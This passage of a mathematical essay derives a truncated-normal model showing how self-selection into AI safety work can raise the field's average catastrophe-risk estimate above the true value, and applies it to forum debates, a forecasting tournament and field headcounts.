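# How a risk cutoff for entry raises the average AI risk estimate inside the field: the truncated-normal model

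## The model, its assumptions and where the idea came from

The truncated-normal model of entry uses elementary statistics to relate who joins a field to what its members believe. Applied to AI risk, it explains how the average estimate among specialists can be too high even if none of them reasons badly. Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and their errors, on some suitable scale, are −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. The errors average 0, so the group's average estimate is exactly right. If only those with errors above 0 are worried enough to work on the problem, two people enter the field, and their errors average +1.5.

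The two who entered can't see their own errors, and each acted sensibly on what they believed. The three who stayed out, whose errors average −1, also acted sensibly.

The model replaces the five people with a large pool, meaning everyone who could enter the field and who forms an estimate of the risk. Write θ for the true value and x for one person's private estimate. Then

x = θ + error,

where the errors are independent from person to person and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The number σ is the noise: about two-thirds of the pool lands within one σ of the truth, and about 95% within two. A person enters if x exceeds a cutoff c. That is the whole model.

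The model uses two standard functions. The normal density, φ, is the height of the bell curve at a point. The cumulative probability, Φ, is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which is the chance that a random draw falls below it; Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Both refer to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the cutoff has to be converted to the same scale. The standardised cutoff, z = (c − θ)/σ, is the distance from the true value to the cutoff in standard deviations of the noise. The entry share, q = 1 − Φ(z), is the fraction of the pool that enters.

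A normal distribution with everything below c removed is called a truncated normal. The entrants' estimates follow this distribution, which gives the model its name. The quantity of interest is the entry bias, B, which is the entrants' average estimate minus the true value. In the example with five people, B was 1.5. With normal errors, B equals σ times a factor that depends only on z.

### Why the estimates are in log-odds

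A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so the model can produce risk estimates that are impossible as probabilities. If the true risk is 5% and people's errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 16% of the pool would have negative risk estimates. If the true risk is high enough, the same problem occurs at the other end, with estimates above 100%.

The model expresses each risk estimate p in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. For an estimate of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so the log-odds are ln(1/19), or about −2.94.

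| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Every log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The scale also suits small risks, where people tend to disagree by factors rather than by percentage points. Going from 1% to 5% is a step of 1.65 in log-odds, nearly as long as the 1.85 step from 5% to 25%, even though it covers four percentage points rather than twenty.

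With the five people on this scale and a true risk of 5%, their estimates are 0.7%, 1.9%, 5%, 12.5% and 28%. The two entrants' estimates average 1.5 above the truth in log-odds, which converts to a risk of 19%.

The average of those five percentages is 9.6%, not 5%, even before anybody has entered or stayed out, because an error of +2 adds 23 percentage points to the estimate and an error of −2 takes away only about 4. A pool that is right on average in log-odds also has the right median, but its mean probability is too high whenever the true risk is below one half. A survey's mean probability therefore includes some of this excess as well as any entry bias.

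### What the model assumes

Four simplifications do most of the work:

- There is one true value, the same for everyone. For an event that happens once or not at all, the natural reading of θ is the log-odds that the available evidence supports.
- Everyone is equally noisy. Someone who has studied the question for ten years and someone who has read one magazine article draw their errors from the same bell curve.
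- The errors are normal. Large errors are rare, and errors upward are as common as errors downward.
- The estimate alone decides who enters. Nobody joins for the salary or the interesting mathematics, and nobody with an estimate above the cutoff stays out because they prefer their present job.

The model also assumes that the pool's average estimate is correct. This assumption is easy to overlook because nothing inside the model could reveal that it had failed. If everyone in the pool has read the same persuasive but mistaken book, the whole bell curve shifts, and the entrants' average estimate includes that shared error as well as the entry bias.

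How much a shared error adds to the field's average error depends on whether the cutoff moves with it. Suppose each of the five people has an extra error of +1, so that the errors run from −1 to +3. If the cutoff also moves up by 1, the same two people enter and their errors average 2.5, which is the old 1.5 plus the shared 1. If the cutoff stays where it was, a third person enters and the average error is 2. The average rises in both cases, but it rises less when the cutoff stays fixed because people with smaller errors of their own also enter.

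Assuming independence also means assuming that people don't correct their estimates by looking at one another's before they decide. This was at issue in a dispute over *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that experts are selected for believing their field's premises, even in a world of perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs and values. This requires only that people meet different evidence, that they choose a field by how much they expect to learn of value there, and that the field looks more valuable to those who accept its premises. A commenter objected that Aumann's agreement theorem rules this out, because rational people who start from the same beliefs, and whose opinions and rationality are common knowledge, cannot go on disagreeing. The essay's author replied that everyone would have to pass on every belief faster than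 anyone could form new ones. The reply seems right about real people choosing careers, but the objection shows why the model needs the assumption that people don't adjust to one another's estimates. A person who noticed that most equally informed people had lower estimates, and gave their views proper weight, would move toward the pool's average, and a pool full of such people would have much less noise for the cutoff to act on.

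### Where the idea came from

Economists worked out the general mechanism without reference to AI. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considered rational people who start from different beliefs and each pick the action they think most likely to succeed. They are more likely to pick an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated, so they end up overoptimistic about their own choices. Van Wesep (2016), in *The Quality of Expertise*, applied this idea to research. People who decide to study a question must believe the study will be fruitful, so if people are right on average about the impact of their work, those who take up a question are the optimists. This argument is about researchers' beliefs in the value of their own work, and extending it to their beliefs about the subject itself requires a further step.

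Writers on AI forecasting took that step, but applied it to when AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be. In their work, "optimism" means expecting human-level AI soon, not expecting it to go well. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated page from a research project on the future of AI, treats a person's view of when such AI will arrive as a product of knowledge and of more or less unrelated influences, such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about progress are more likely to enter the field of AI. Among AI researchers, those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to go into artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subfield that aims to build it, so AGI researchers have been selected for optimism twice.

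AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, last updated in November 2020, comes closest to stating the model in words. It says in parentheses that "even among unbiased but noisy forecasters" a field's views will lean toward optimism if only the most optimistic people enter it. Grace's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015) had made nearly the same point, that AGI researchers will be more optimistic about AGI than other AI researchers even if everybody is reasonable and equally well informed.

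The evidence came from a collection of public predictions arranged by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk. For predictions made since 2000, the median year by which human-level AI became more likely than not was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These medians are based on only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 6 from the last group, according to AI Impacts.

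AI Impacts treated such gaps as a rough upper limit on the size of the bias. The gaps were about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It reasoned that several factors could push the groups apart in the observed direction and few obvious ones could push the other way, so selection probably accounts for no more than the whole gap.

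The gap between entrants and stayers also overstates the entrants' bias because it includes the stayers' error in the opposite direction. In the five-person example, the two entrants average 1.5 too high and the three stayers average 1 too low, so the groups differ by 2.5. If the pool's average is right, the two groups' errors cancel when weighted by group size (2 × 1.5 = 3 × 1). If one person in ten enters, the other nine are off by only a ninth as much on average, so nearly all of the gap is the entrants' own bias. AI Impacts also argued, without the arithmetic, that most of the bias should be in the selected group because the group left behind is much larger.

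The limit is only approximate, though. AGI researchers may simply know more, and AI Impacts conceded that this explanation is hard to rule out. It also noted that expertise could shift estimates in either direction. If what insiders know points to later dates, the selection bias could be larger than the gap, because their knowledge would cancel part of the bias. AI Impacts also reported that computer scientists and other academics held rather similar views in a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. That result fits poorly with the whole account, although AI Impacts had not examined it in any detail.

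Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence reading group 2*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, observed that the AGI researchers' predictions looked like the most optimistic half of the AI researchers' predictions, which is roughly what a cutoff would produce. A year later, Grace was more doubtful that the shapes of the distributions could be used to identify a cutoff. Researchers who underestimate how long their own projects will take would shift the whole curve toward earlier dates, and real expertise might narrow it, but with data this rough, all of these explanations would produce similar graphs.

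Her figures count against a strict cutoff. About 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If the predicted date alone had sorted people into the two groups, the groups would not have overlapped and the figure would have been 100%. Some AGI researchers must have joined the field for other reasons or changed their predictions after joining.

The argument was applied to AI risk itself in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Rob Bensinger thought this far too low and replied that public estimates tended to be lower than specialists' estimates. In 2017 he had guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance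 of a permanent and drastic loss, caused by unsolved technical safety problems, above 10%. Rohin Shah, another participant, doubted the 80% figure and offered to bet on it. Also in 2017, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, had given a range of 1% to 10% for a severe catastrophe from AI within a century. Bensinger accepted that someone could defend a lower number by saying that the field was crazy and its members very wrong.

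Max Daniel answered on 30 April 2021 that there was a milder option. People are more likely to work on AI safety if they think a catastrophe is more likely, so anyone who treats safety researchers' beliefs as evidence has to correct for that. He then made the noise argument in almost the same form as the model. If an unbiased but noisy process determines everyone's credence (the probability a person assigns to the catastrophe), noise pushes some people's credences high enough that they enter AI safety, and the correct figure is lower than the one they give. He added that the correction could run the other way if the early entrants were better at seeing the danger. Carlsmith, replying to Bensinger the same night, also thought it obvious that there were strong selection effects among safety researchers.

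Bensinger liked the correction but returned to the question of its size four weeks later. If 80% of a field put the risk above 10%, many of them well above, while the credible range stopped at 10%, he thought the disagreement would not be small and would start to suggest that something was seriously wrong with the field. Daniel had not given a number for his correction. The closest anyone in the thread came was Ryan Carey in June 2021, after Shah had posted survey results. Carey put Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours and some older estimates at around 3%, and AI safety researchers at around 30%. He said the second camp was self-selected for severe concern, and suspected that the first gained credibility from its low figures. The distance from 3% to 30% is 2.63 in log-odds, so the entry bias would have to be that large if 3% were the true value and selection explained the whole difference.

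## When half the pool enters: deriving the entrants' average

The factor that multiplies σ in the entry bias is easiest to derive when the cutoff equals the true value, so that half the pool enters.

### The derivation

The first step is to measure each person's error in units of the noise. Write x = θ + σt, where t follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone with t = 2 has an estimate two standard deviations above the truth. The entry condition x > c then becomes t > z. Everyone shares the same θ and σ, so both come outside the average:

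E[x | x > c] = θ + σ E[t | t > z].

Here E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "among people with". We still need to find the average t among people whose t exceeds z.

An average is a total divided by a headcount. On a continuous curve, the total is an integral in which each error t is weighted by φ(t), which measures how common errors near t are. The headcount is the fraction of the pool above z, which is the entry share.

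E[t | t > z] = ∫ tφ(t) dt ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), with the integral running from z to infinity.

The formula for the bell curve is φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π), and its derivative is φ′(t) = −tφ(t). So tφ(t) is the rate at which the curve falls at t, and integrating it from z to infinity gives the curve's total fall beyond z. The curve has height φ(z) at z and approaches zero far to the right, so the integral equals φ(z).

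Putting this back into the first equation gives

E[x | x > c] = θ + σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) = θ + σλ(z).

The function λ(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) is the inverse Mills ratio, and the entry bias is B = σλ(z).

λ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it, so it measures how concentrated the entrants are at the cutoff. At z = 0 it's about 0.8, so raising the cutoff by a tenth of a standard deviation would turn away about 8% of the entrants. When t is the age of a component, engineers call λ the hazard rate, which is the rate at which components still working at age z fail just afterwards. For the normal curve, λ also equals the average beyond the cutoff, because φ′(t) = −tφ(t). The two differ for most other curves, so errors with another distribution need their own formula.

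### The name and the earlier history

The inverse Mills ratio is named after John P. Mills, who in 1926 published a table of the tail's area divided by the curve's height at the tail's edge. The model uses the inverse, height divided by area.

The function is much older than the table. Gasull and Utzet (2013), in *Approximating Mills ratio*, trace it to Laplace, who met it in 1805 while analysing hypotheses about how the atmosphere refracts light. Laplace expressed it as a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end. Turned over to give λ, it reads

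λ(z) = z + 1/(z + 2/(z + 3/(z + …))).

Stopping early gives an approximation. At z = 2, the first four approximations are 2, 2.5, 2.333 and 2.389, which are alternately below and above the correct value of 2.373 and get closer to it each time.

Laplace stated his continued fraction for the normal tail with almost no explanation, according to Baez (2020) in *Chasing the Tail of the Gaussian (Part 2)*. Jacobi proved it in 1834, in a two-page paper in Latin. In *On Laplace Continued Fraction for the Normal Integral*, Lee calls it by far the best approximation to the normal tail beyond z = 3. It converges for every z above 0 but fails at z = 0, which is the cutoff when half the pool enters. The area above that cutoff is exactly one half, so λ needs no approximation.

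### A true risk of 5%

If the cutoff equals the true value, c = θ, then z = 0 and half the pool enters. The height of the bell curve at 0 is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and dividing by one half doubles it to √(2/π), or about 0.798. *Exact Bounds on the Inverse Mills Ratio and Its Derivatives* (Pinelis, 2015) gives the same value for the ratio at zero.

If the true risk is 5%, which is −2.944 in log-odds, and σ = 1, about two-thirds of the pool has estimates between 1.9% and 12.5%. The entrants' average is −2.944 + 0.798, or about −2.15, which converts to 10.5%. This is about double the true risk, even though everyone in the pool used an unbiased method and half the pool has estimates below 5%.

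An entry bias of 0.798 multiplies the odds by 2.22 whatever the true risk is. The entrants' average would convert to 2.2% if the true risk were 1%, and to 42.5% if it were 25%. The probability therefore roughly doubles only when the true risk is small, because odds and probabilities are then nearly the same.

Carey's two camps estimate the risk at 3% and 30%. Selection would need to produce a bias of 2.63 to explain that whole gap. With half the pool entering and σ = 1, the bias is 0.798, less than a third of that, so most of the gap would have to come from something else.

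### Why the entrants agree more than the pool

Removing the lower half of the pool also brings the remaining estimates closer together. To find out by how much, we compute their variance, which is the average squared distance from their own mean. It equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. We already know that the entrants' average is λ, so we only need their average t².

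Since tφ(t) = −φ′(t), integration by parts gives

∫ t²φ(t) dt = zφ(z) + (1 − Φ(z)), again from z to infinity.

Dividing by 1 − Φ(z) makes the average square 1 + zλ. Subtracting λ² and returning to the original units gives

entrants' variance = σ²(1 + zλ − λ²).

The online course text *Censored and Truncated Data* gives this variance as σ²(1 − δ), where δ = λ(λ − z) always lies between 0 and 1. The entrants' variance is therefore smaller than the pool's at every cutoff.

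At z = 0 the variance of the entrants' estimates is σ²(1 − 2/π), or 0.363σ², and the standard deviation is 0.603σ. The entrants therefore disagree with one another only about 60% as much as the whole pool does. In this model the cutoff alone causes the closer agreement, so it isn't evidence that people in the field know more, although knowledge does tend to bring estimates together.

The entrants are no more accurate than the pool. Their average squared distance from the true value is σ²(1 + zλ), which at z = 0 equals the pool's σ². Of this, 0.363σ² is disagreement among the entrants and 0.637σ² is the square of their shared bias. The pool's error is all disagreement, so it averages out, but averaging the entrants' estimates leaves their shared bias in place.

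Suppose a survey samples 100 entrants at random, with σ = 1 and a true risk of 5% as before. The standard error of their average is 0.06 in log-odds, so the 95% confidence interval around 10.5% runs from about 9.4% to 11.6%, well above the true 5%. Surveying 10,000 entrants would make the interval ten times narrower on the log-odds scale, but it would still be centred on 10.5%.

The smaller spread can also mislead someone who tries to correct for the bias. If they use the entrants' own standard deviation as the noise, they get a correction of 0.798 × 0.603, or 0.48, when the right correction is 0.80. Dividing the observed spread by 0.603 first recovers σ, provided the errors are normal and half the pool entered.

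### The entrants' median

Surveys of AI risk often report a median, which selection shifts by a different amount. Half of the entrants lie above their median, so a fraction q/2 of the whole pool does too. The entrants' median is therefore the point in the pool with a fraction 1 − q/2 below it:

entrants' median = θ + σΦ⁻¹(1 − q/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is Φ run backwards, from a probability to a position on the bell curve. When half the pool enters, 1 − q/2 is 0.75, and the entrants' median is simply the pool's upper quartile, θ + 0.674σ. In the example this is 9.4%.

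The median is a little lower than the mean because the cutoff leaves a long tail only on the high side. One entrant in twenty has an estimate above 27%, and these high estimates raise the mean but hardly affect the median. They have a stronger effect if a survey averages the percentages directly, which gives 11.9%. The median is the least inflated of the three figures, but it is still nearly twice the true risk.

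### Those who stay out

The same argument gives the average among people below the cutoff. From far on the left up to z, the bell curve rises by φ(z) in total, so the integral of tφ(t) over that range is −φ(z). Dividing by the fraction of the pool that stays out, Φ(z), gives

stayers' average = θ − σφ(z)/Φ(z).

The two groups' estimates should average to the truth when weighted by size. The entrants contribute an error of (1 − Φ(z)) × σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) = σφ(z), and those who stay out contribute −σφ(z), so the errors cancel at every cutoff. When half the pool enters, those who stay out are 0.798σ too low on average, and in the example their average converts to 2.3%. The truth is then exactly midway between the two groups' averages in log-odds.

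This formula helps settle an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Few participants changed their minds, even though the tournament paid people for persuading others. At least in this setting, that fits the model's assumption that people don't correct their estimates by looking at one another's.

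In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, TeddyW (2023) reported that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3.9% for the median AI expert, and concluded that everyone should revise their views. In the comments, one participant suggested that people are more likely to become AI safety experts if they overestimate the risk. Another found this plausible but objected that it "cuts both ways", because forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have left to become safety researchers, so the remaining forecasters would be selected for low estimates.

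The objection is right about the direction. Whenever anyone leaves because of a high estimate, the people left behind average too low. But the size of their error depends on how many have left:

| Share of the pool that enters | Stayers' average relative to the truth |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.80σ |
| 20% | −0.35σ |
| 10% | −0.19σ |
| 1.1% | −0.03σ |

The last row is closest to a small field drawing on a large pool. With σ = 1 and a true risk of 5%, the stayers' average would convert to 4.9%. The entrants' bias in that row is about 90 times the stayers'.

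If the pool is right on average, the stayers' average error is a fraction q of the gap between the groups, whether or not the errors are normal. The gap between 0.38% and 3.9% is 2.36 in log-odds. Suppose that selection explains all of this gap and that the medians can stand in for averages. If 1.1% of the pool had entered, correcting for the stayers' error would raise the superforecasters' figure only from 0.38% to 0.39%. If half had entered, it would rise to 1.2%.

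The tournament's groups fit the model only loosely. Another commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* said that the study had recruited AI experts rather than AI safety workers, and that many of them seemed to have thought little about the risk, though the commenter later became less sure of this. If the first impression was right, a cutoff for entering AI safety can't explain much of their higher estimates. The superforecasters aren't a random sample of people who stayed out of the field either, because they were chosen for their track records.

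The objection would be stronger if the relevant pool were much smaller than the general population of potential entrants. The size of the forecasters' bias depends on the share of them who left for AI safety, and nobody in the thread gave a figure for that. If one in five had left, the average estimate of those remaining would be 0.35σ too low. With σ = 1, that would turn a true 5% into 3.6%. The two biases would be equally large only if half of all forecasters had left.

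## When the cutoff is stricter

Most people with an opinion about AI risk do other work. In the model, a field that small corresponds to a cutoff well above the true value. The table below keeps σ = 1 and the true risk at 5%, and raises the cutoff by one unit of log-odds per row.

| z | Cutoff as a probability | Entry share | λ | Overshoot | Entrants' average as a probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
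| −1 | 1.9% | 84% | 0.288 | 1.288 | 6.6% |
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 15.9% | 1.525 | 0.525 | 19.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 2.3% | 2.373 | 0.373 | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.13% | 3.283 | 0.283 | 58% |

Because σ = 1, λ is also the entry bias in log-odds, and the overshoot (the entrants' average estimate minus the cutoff) is λ − z.

In the first row, only people with very low estimates stay out, so the average rises from 5% to just 6.6%. In the last row, about one person in 740 enters, and the average estimate among those who enter is above 50%, although the true risk is still 5%.

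A strict cutoff also makes the typical entrant less accurate than the typical member of the pool. The entrants' average squared error is σ²(1 + zλ). This equals the pool's error when half the pool enters (z = 0), but is 2.5 times the pool's at z = 1 and nearly 11 times at z = 3. As the cutoff rises from z = 0 to z = 3, the standard deviation of the entrants' estimates falls from 0.60σ to 0.27σ, so they agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate.

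### How fast the bias rises

If the cutoff rises by 0.1 and σ = 1, the entrants closest to it, roughly 0.1λ of the field, drop out. Each of them was below the field's average by about the overshoot, λ − z, so their departure raises the average by about 0.1 × λ × (λ − z). At z = 1, about 15% of the entrants leave, each about 0.525 below the average, and the average rises by 0.08.

Calculus gives the same result for any σ. Differentiating λ = φ/(1 − Φ), with φ′(z) = −zφ(z), gives

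λ′(z) = −zφ/(1 − Φ) + φ²/(1 − Φ)² = λ(λ − z).

The bias is B = σλ(z), and z rises by 1/σ for each unit that c rises. The two factors of σ cancel:

dB/dc = λ(λ − z).

This is always positive, because λ is the average of values that all exceed z. A stricter cutoff therefore always means a larger bias. The rate is also always below 1. The entrants' variance is σ²(1 + zλ − λ²), so

dB/dc = 1 − (entrants' variance)/σ²,

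and the variance can't be zero or negative. Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, needed the same identity for a quite different purpose, the analysis of a mathematical model of memory storage in a simple neural network.

The rate is 0.37 at z = −1, 0.64 at z = 0, 0.80 at z = 1, 0.89 at z = 2 and 0.93 at z = 3. By the last row of the table, the entrants' average rises almost as fast as the cutoff.

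### Why the overshoot shrinks to nothing

Since the bias always rises by less than the cutoff, the overshoot must keep falling. The shape of the bell curve explains why it falls all the way to zero. At a distance u above z, the curve's height relative to its height at z is

φ(z + u)/φ(z) = e^(−zu − u²/2).

Half a unit above the cutoff, the curve is 88% as high as it is at the cutoff if z = 0, but only 20% as high if z = 3. As a result, 38% of entrants are within half a unit of the cutoff in the first case and 83% in the second. When nearly all entrants are just above the cutoff, raising the cutoff raises their average by nearly the same amount.

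For large z, the curve falls so quickly that the u² term hardly matters. The distances above the cutoff are then approximately exponentially distributed with mean 1/z, so the overshoot is roughly 1/z. The overshoot declines slowly and is still about 0.1 at z = 10.

This makes the field's average a poor guide to the true risk. Suppose the cutoff stays at 28% and the true risk varies:

| True risk | Entry share | Entrants' average |
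| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9% | 0.13% | 34% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 12.5% | 15.9% | 40% |

From the first row to the last, the true risk rises more than sixfold and the number of entrants grows by a factor of more than 100, but the entrants' average estimate rises by only about six percentage points. If we knew the cutoff was fixed, the size of the field would therefore be a much better guide to the risk than its members' average estimate. But the cutoff may fall, for instance when funding makes the work easier to take up, and the field then grows even if the risk hasn't changed.

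### Bounds on λ

Calculating λ exactly requires the area under the normal curve, but simple bounds are often good enough. For every positive z,

z < λ(z) ≤ z + 1/z.

Gordon established both bounds in 1941. The lower one holds because the entrants' average must exceed the cutoff. The upper one holds because λ increases at the rate λ(λ − z), which is less than 1, so the overshoot λ − z is less than 1/λ, which is less than 1/z. At z = 2 the bounds are 2 and 2.5. With a true risk of 5%, the entrants' average must then be between 28% and 39%, and the correct figure is 36%.

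Solving the same inequality directly for λ gives a tighter upper bound, λ < (z + √(z² + 4))/2, which Gasull and Utzet credit to Birnbaum. At z = 3 the bound is 3.303, close to the true value of 3.283.

The bound z + 1/z is useless near z = 0, where 1/z grows without limit. Pinelis proved a bound that works there:

λ(z) < z + √(2/π) for z > 0,

with equality at z = 0. It also follows from the falling overshoot, which is √(2/π), or 0.798, when half the pool enters and only shrinks as the cutoff rises. So if the cutoff is at or above the true value, the entrants' average can't be more than about 0.8σ above the cutoff, however strict the cutoff is. The bound is loosest near z = 1.71, where λ is about 84% of it. Beyond z = 1.25, z + 1/z is the tighter of the two.

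### Each step adds more than the one before

The four steps in the first table, from z = −1 to z = 3, add 0.51, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.91 to the bias. At any cutoff, an equal step up in z adds more than the one before, because λ is convex, meaning its slope always increases.

Birnbaum implicitly conjectured this in 1950, according to Gasull and Utzet, and Sampford and Shenton proved it independently a few years later. Gasull and Utzet prove it for z ≥ 0 by replacing the normal tail with upper and lower approximations built from polynomials. This reduces the problem to showing that certain polynomials with rational coefficients have no roots in the relevant range, which a finite calculation can settle.

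Barrow and Cohen (1954), in *On Some Functions Involving Mill's Ratio*, proved an equivalent inequality for every finite cutoff, including negative ones. They were working on how to estimate a population's characteristics from a truncated sample. *On Mill's Ratio* (1970) credits an earlier proof of Birnbaum's conjectured inequalities only for large z, and offers a new proof for all finite z. If these were the same inequalities, Barrow and Cohen had already proved them for all finite z in 1954.

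A short proof is possible with the tools in Nakajima's paper. Let Y be an entrant's distance above the cutoff in units of the noise, and let d = λ − z be its average. Integration by parts gives

E[Y²] = 1 − zd and E[Y³] = (z² + 2)d − z.

Because Y is never negative, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives E[Y]E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]². Substituting the expressions above and simplifying leaves 2d² + zd − 1 ≥ 0. The inequality is strict because entrants' distances vary. Differentiating λ′ once more gives

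λ″(z) = λ(2d² + zd − 1),

which is therefore positive for every z.

Because the bias is convex in the cutoff, putting the average cutoff into the formula understates the expected bias when the cutoff is uncertain. If z is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the expected bias is 2.404σ, whereas the formula gives 2.373σ at the average, z = 2. The difference is small even with this much uncertainty.

### Finding the cutoff from the entry share

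Nobody can see the cutoff directly. It would be hard to find by asking people, too, since few of them chose their career by comparing a probability with a threshold. The model makes this unnecessary, because the entry share determines z:

z = Φ⁻¹(1 − q), and so B = σφ(z)/q.

If 2.3% of the pool enters, the cutoff must be two standard deviations above the true value, whatever that value is. So we can calculate the bias from just the size of the noise, the number of entrants and the size of the pool.

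*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates the number of entrants at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400, of which 300 were technical. Two people working half-time count as one full-time equivalent. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation.

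There is no comparable count of the pool, so the sizes below are assumptions. The last column again uses σ = 1 and a true risk of 5%.

| Assumed pool | Entry share | z | λ | Entrants' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 11% | 1.23 | 1.71 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 2.29 | 2.63 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 3.06 | 3.34 | 60% |

A pool 100 times larger roughly doubles the bias in log-odds, which moves the entrants' average from 23% to 60%. Anyone correcting a survey for selection therefore has to specify who belongs to the pool, and a vague definition leaves a wide range of possible corrections.

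Errors in the headcount affect λ less. A commenter on McAleese's analysis noticed that the estimates for past years kept being revised upward, and suggested that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher. With a pool of 100,000, a headcount of 1,650 would lower λ from 2.63 to 2.49, and one of 2,200 would lower it to 2.39. The field may also have grown since the count was made in September 2025. If it kept growing at the rates McAleese fitted, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, it would have reached nearly 1,400 people by September 2026, and λ would be 2.56.

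The middle row's λ equals the gap in log-odds between Carey's two camps, at 3% and 30%. If half the pool enters, selection can explain only part of that gap, but if 1.1% enters and σ = 1, it can explain all of it. This shows that selection alone could be large enough to produce the gap, which Bensinger had doubted. It isn't evidence that selection did produce it, because the match is a coincidence of two assumed numbers, the pool size and the noise.

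For a given entry share, these values of λ are also the highest possible. No group containing 1.1% of the pool can have a higher average estimate than the 1.1% with the highest estimates. If some entrants had lower estimates than people who stayed out, the true entry bias would be smaller than the formula predicts.

### What happens as the field grows

If the pool stays at 100,000 and the number of entrants grows from 400 to 1,100, λ falls from 2.96 to 2.63. In the example, the cutoff falls from 43% to 34%, and the entrants' average risk estimate falls from 50% to 42%. Surveys of the field would show this drop even though nobody had changed their mind and no new evidence had appeared.

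All of that change comes from the newcomers. The original 400 still average 50%, while the 700 who joined later have estimates between the new cutoff and the old one, and average 38%. A difference between veterans and newcomers would therefore suggest that the cutoff has fallen, but wouldn't prove it, since people's views may also change after years in the field.

The headcount includes people who entered under different cutoffs. In this example it still identifies the current cutoff, because everyone who passed the old, higher cutoff also passes the new one, so the 1,100 are exactly the people above 34%. If the cutoff had risen instead, people who entered under the lower cutoff might have stayed, and the headcount would no longer identify the cutoff that newcomers face.

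The fall in λ may also be smaller than these figures imply. The 2025 analysis covers more organisations than the 2022 one, so part of the apparent growth comes from counting more thoroughly. Working back from 2025 at McAleese's fitted growth rates gives about 570 people in 2022, which would put λ at 2.85 for that year.

The pool has probably grown as well. Another commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that AI capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If the pool started at 100,000 in 2022 and grew by 40% a year, it would have reached about 274,000 by 2025. The entry share would still be 0.4%, and λ would still be 2.96. At 30% a year, λ would have fallen only to 2.89.

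Even with a fixed pool, the entry share could rise because the cutoff fell or because the true risk rose while the cutoff stayed the same. Both changes reduce the bias by the same amount, but they affect the entrants' average differently. If a lower cutoff causes the growth, the average falls from 50% to 42%. If a rise in the true risk from 5% to 7% causes the same growth, the average is about 51%. Headcount alone can't distinguish these cases, but repeated surveys might.

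### Two cutoffs in a row

People often enter a specialised field in stages, for example by moving first into AI and then into AI safety. AI Impacts described AGI researchers as selected twice for their optimism about timelines, which might suggest that the biases from the two stages add up.

The biases from the two stages don't add up if both stages use the same estimate. Suppose people enter AI if x > a and then enter safety if x > b. Those who pass both stages are the people whose estimate exceeds the higher of a and b. With a at z = 1 and b at z = 2, the safety researchers are the 2.3% of the pool above z = 2, and their bias is 2.37σ, the same as it would be without the first stage. If the cutoffs were swapped, everyone who entered AI would already be above the safety cutoff, so the second stage would exclude nobody.

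The result depends on both stages using the same estimate of the same quantity. If people enter AI because they expect progress to be fast, and enter safety because they think the risk is high, the two stages select on different beliefs. A person may also form a new estimate, with a new error, after several years in AI, and the second cutoff then applies to that estimate.

When people enter in successive stages, calculating the entry share from the wrong pool can also give a misleading average. In the example, 15.9% of the original pool enters AI, and about one in seven of those people goes on to safety. Treating the AI researchers as the pool gives an entry share of 14.3% and a λ of 1.58, which would put the safety researchers' average at 20% if the true risk is 5%. Their actual average is 36%. The calculation fails because the AI researchers' estimates are already too high on average and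 no longer follow a normal curve. Likewise, the λ of 1.71 for the assumed pool of 10,000 is right only if those people weren't selected for high risk estimates.

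## When the estimates are noisier

Most of the examples so far use σ = 1, but people may well disagree more than that. If the true risk is 5%, the middle two-thirds of the pool's estimates run from 0.7% to 28% with σ = 2, and from 0.1% to 74% with σ = 4.

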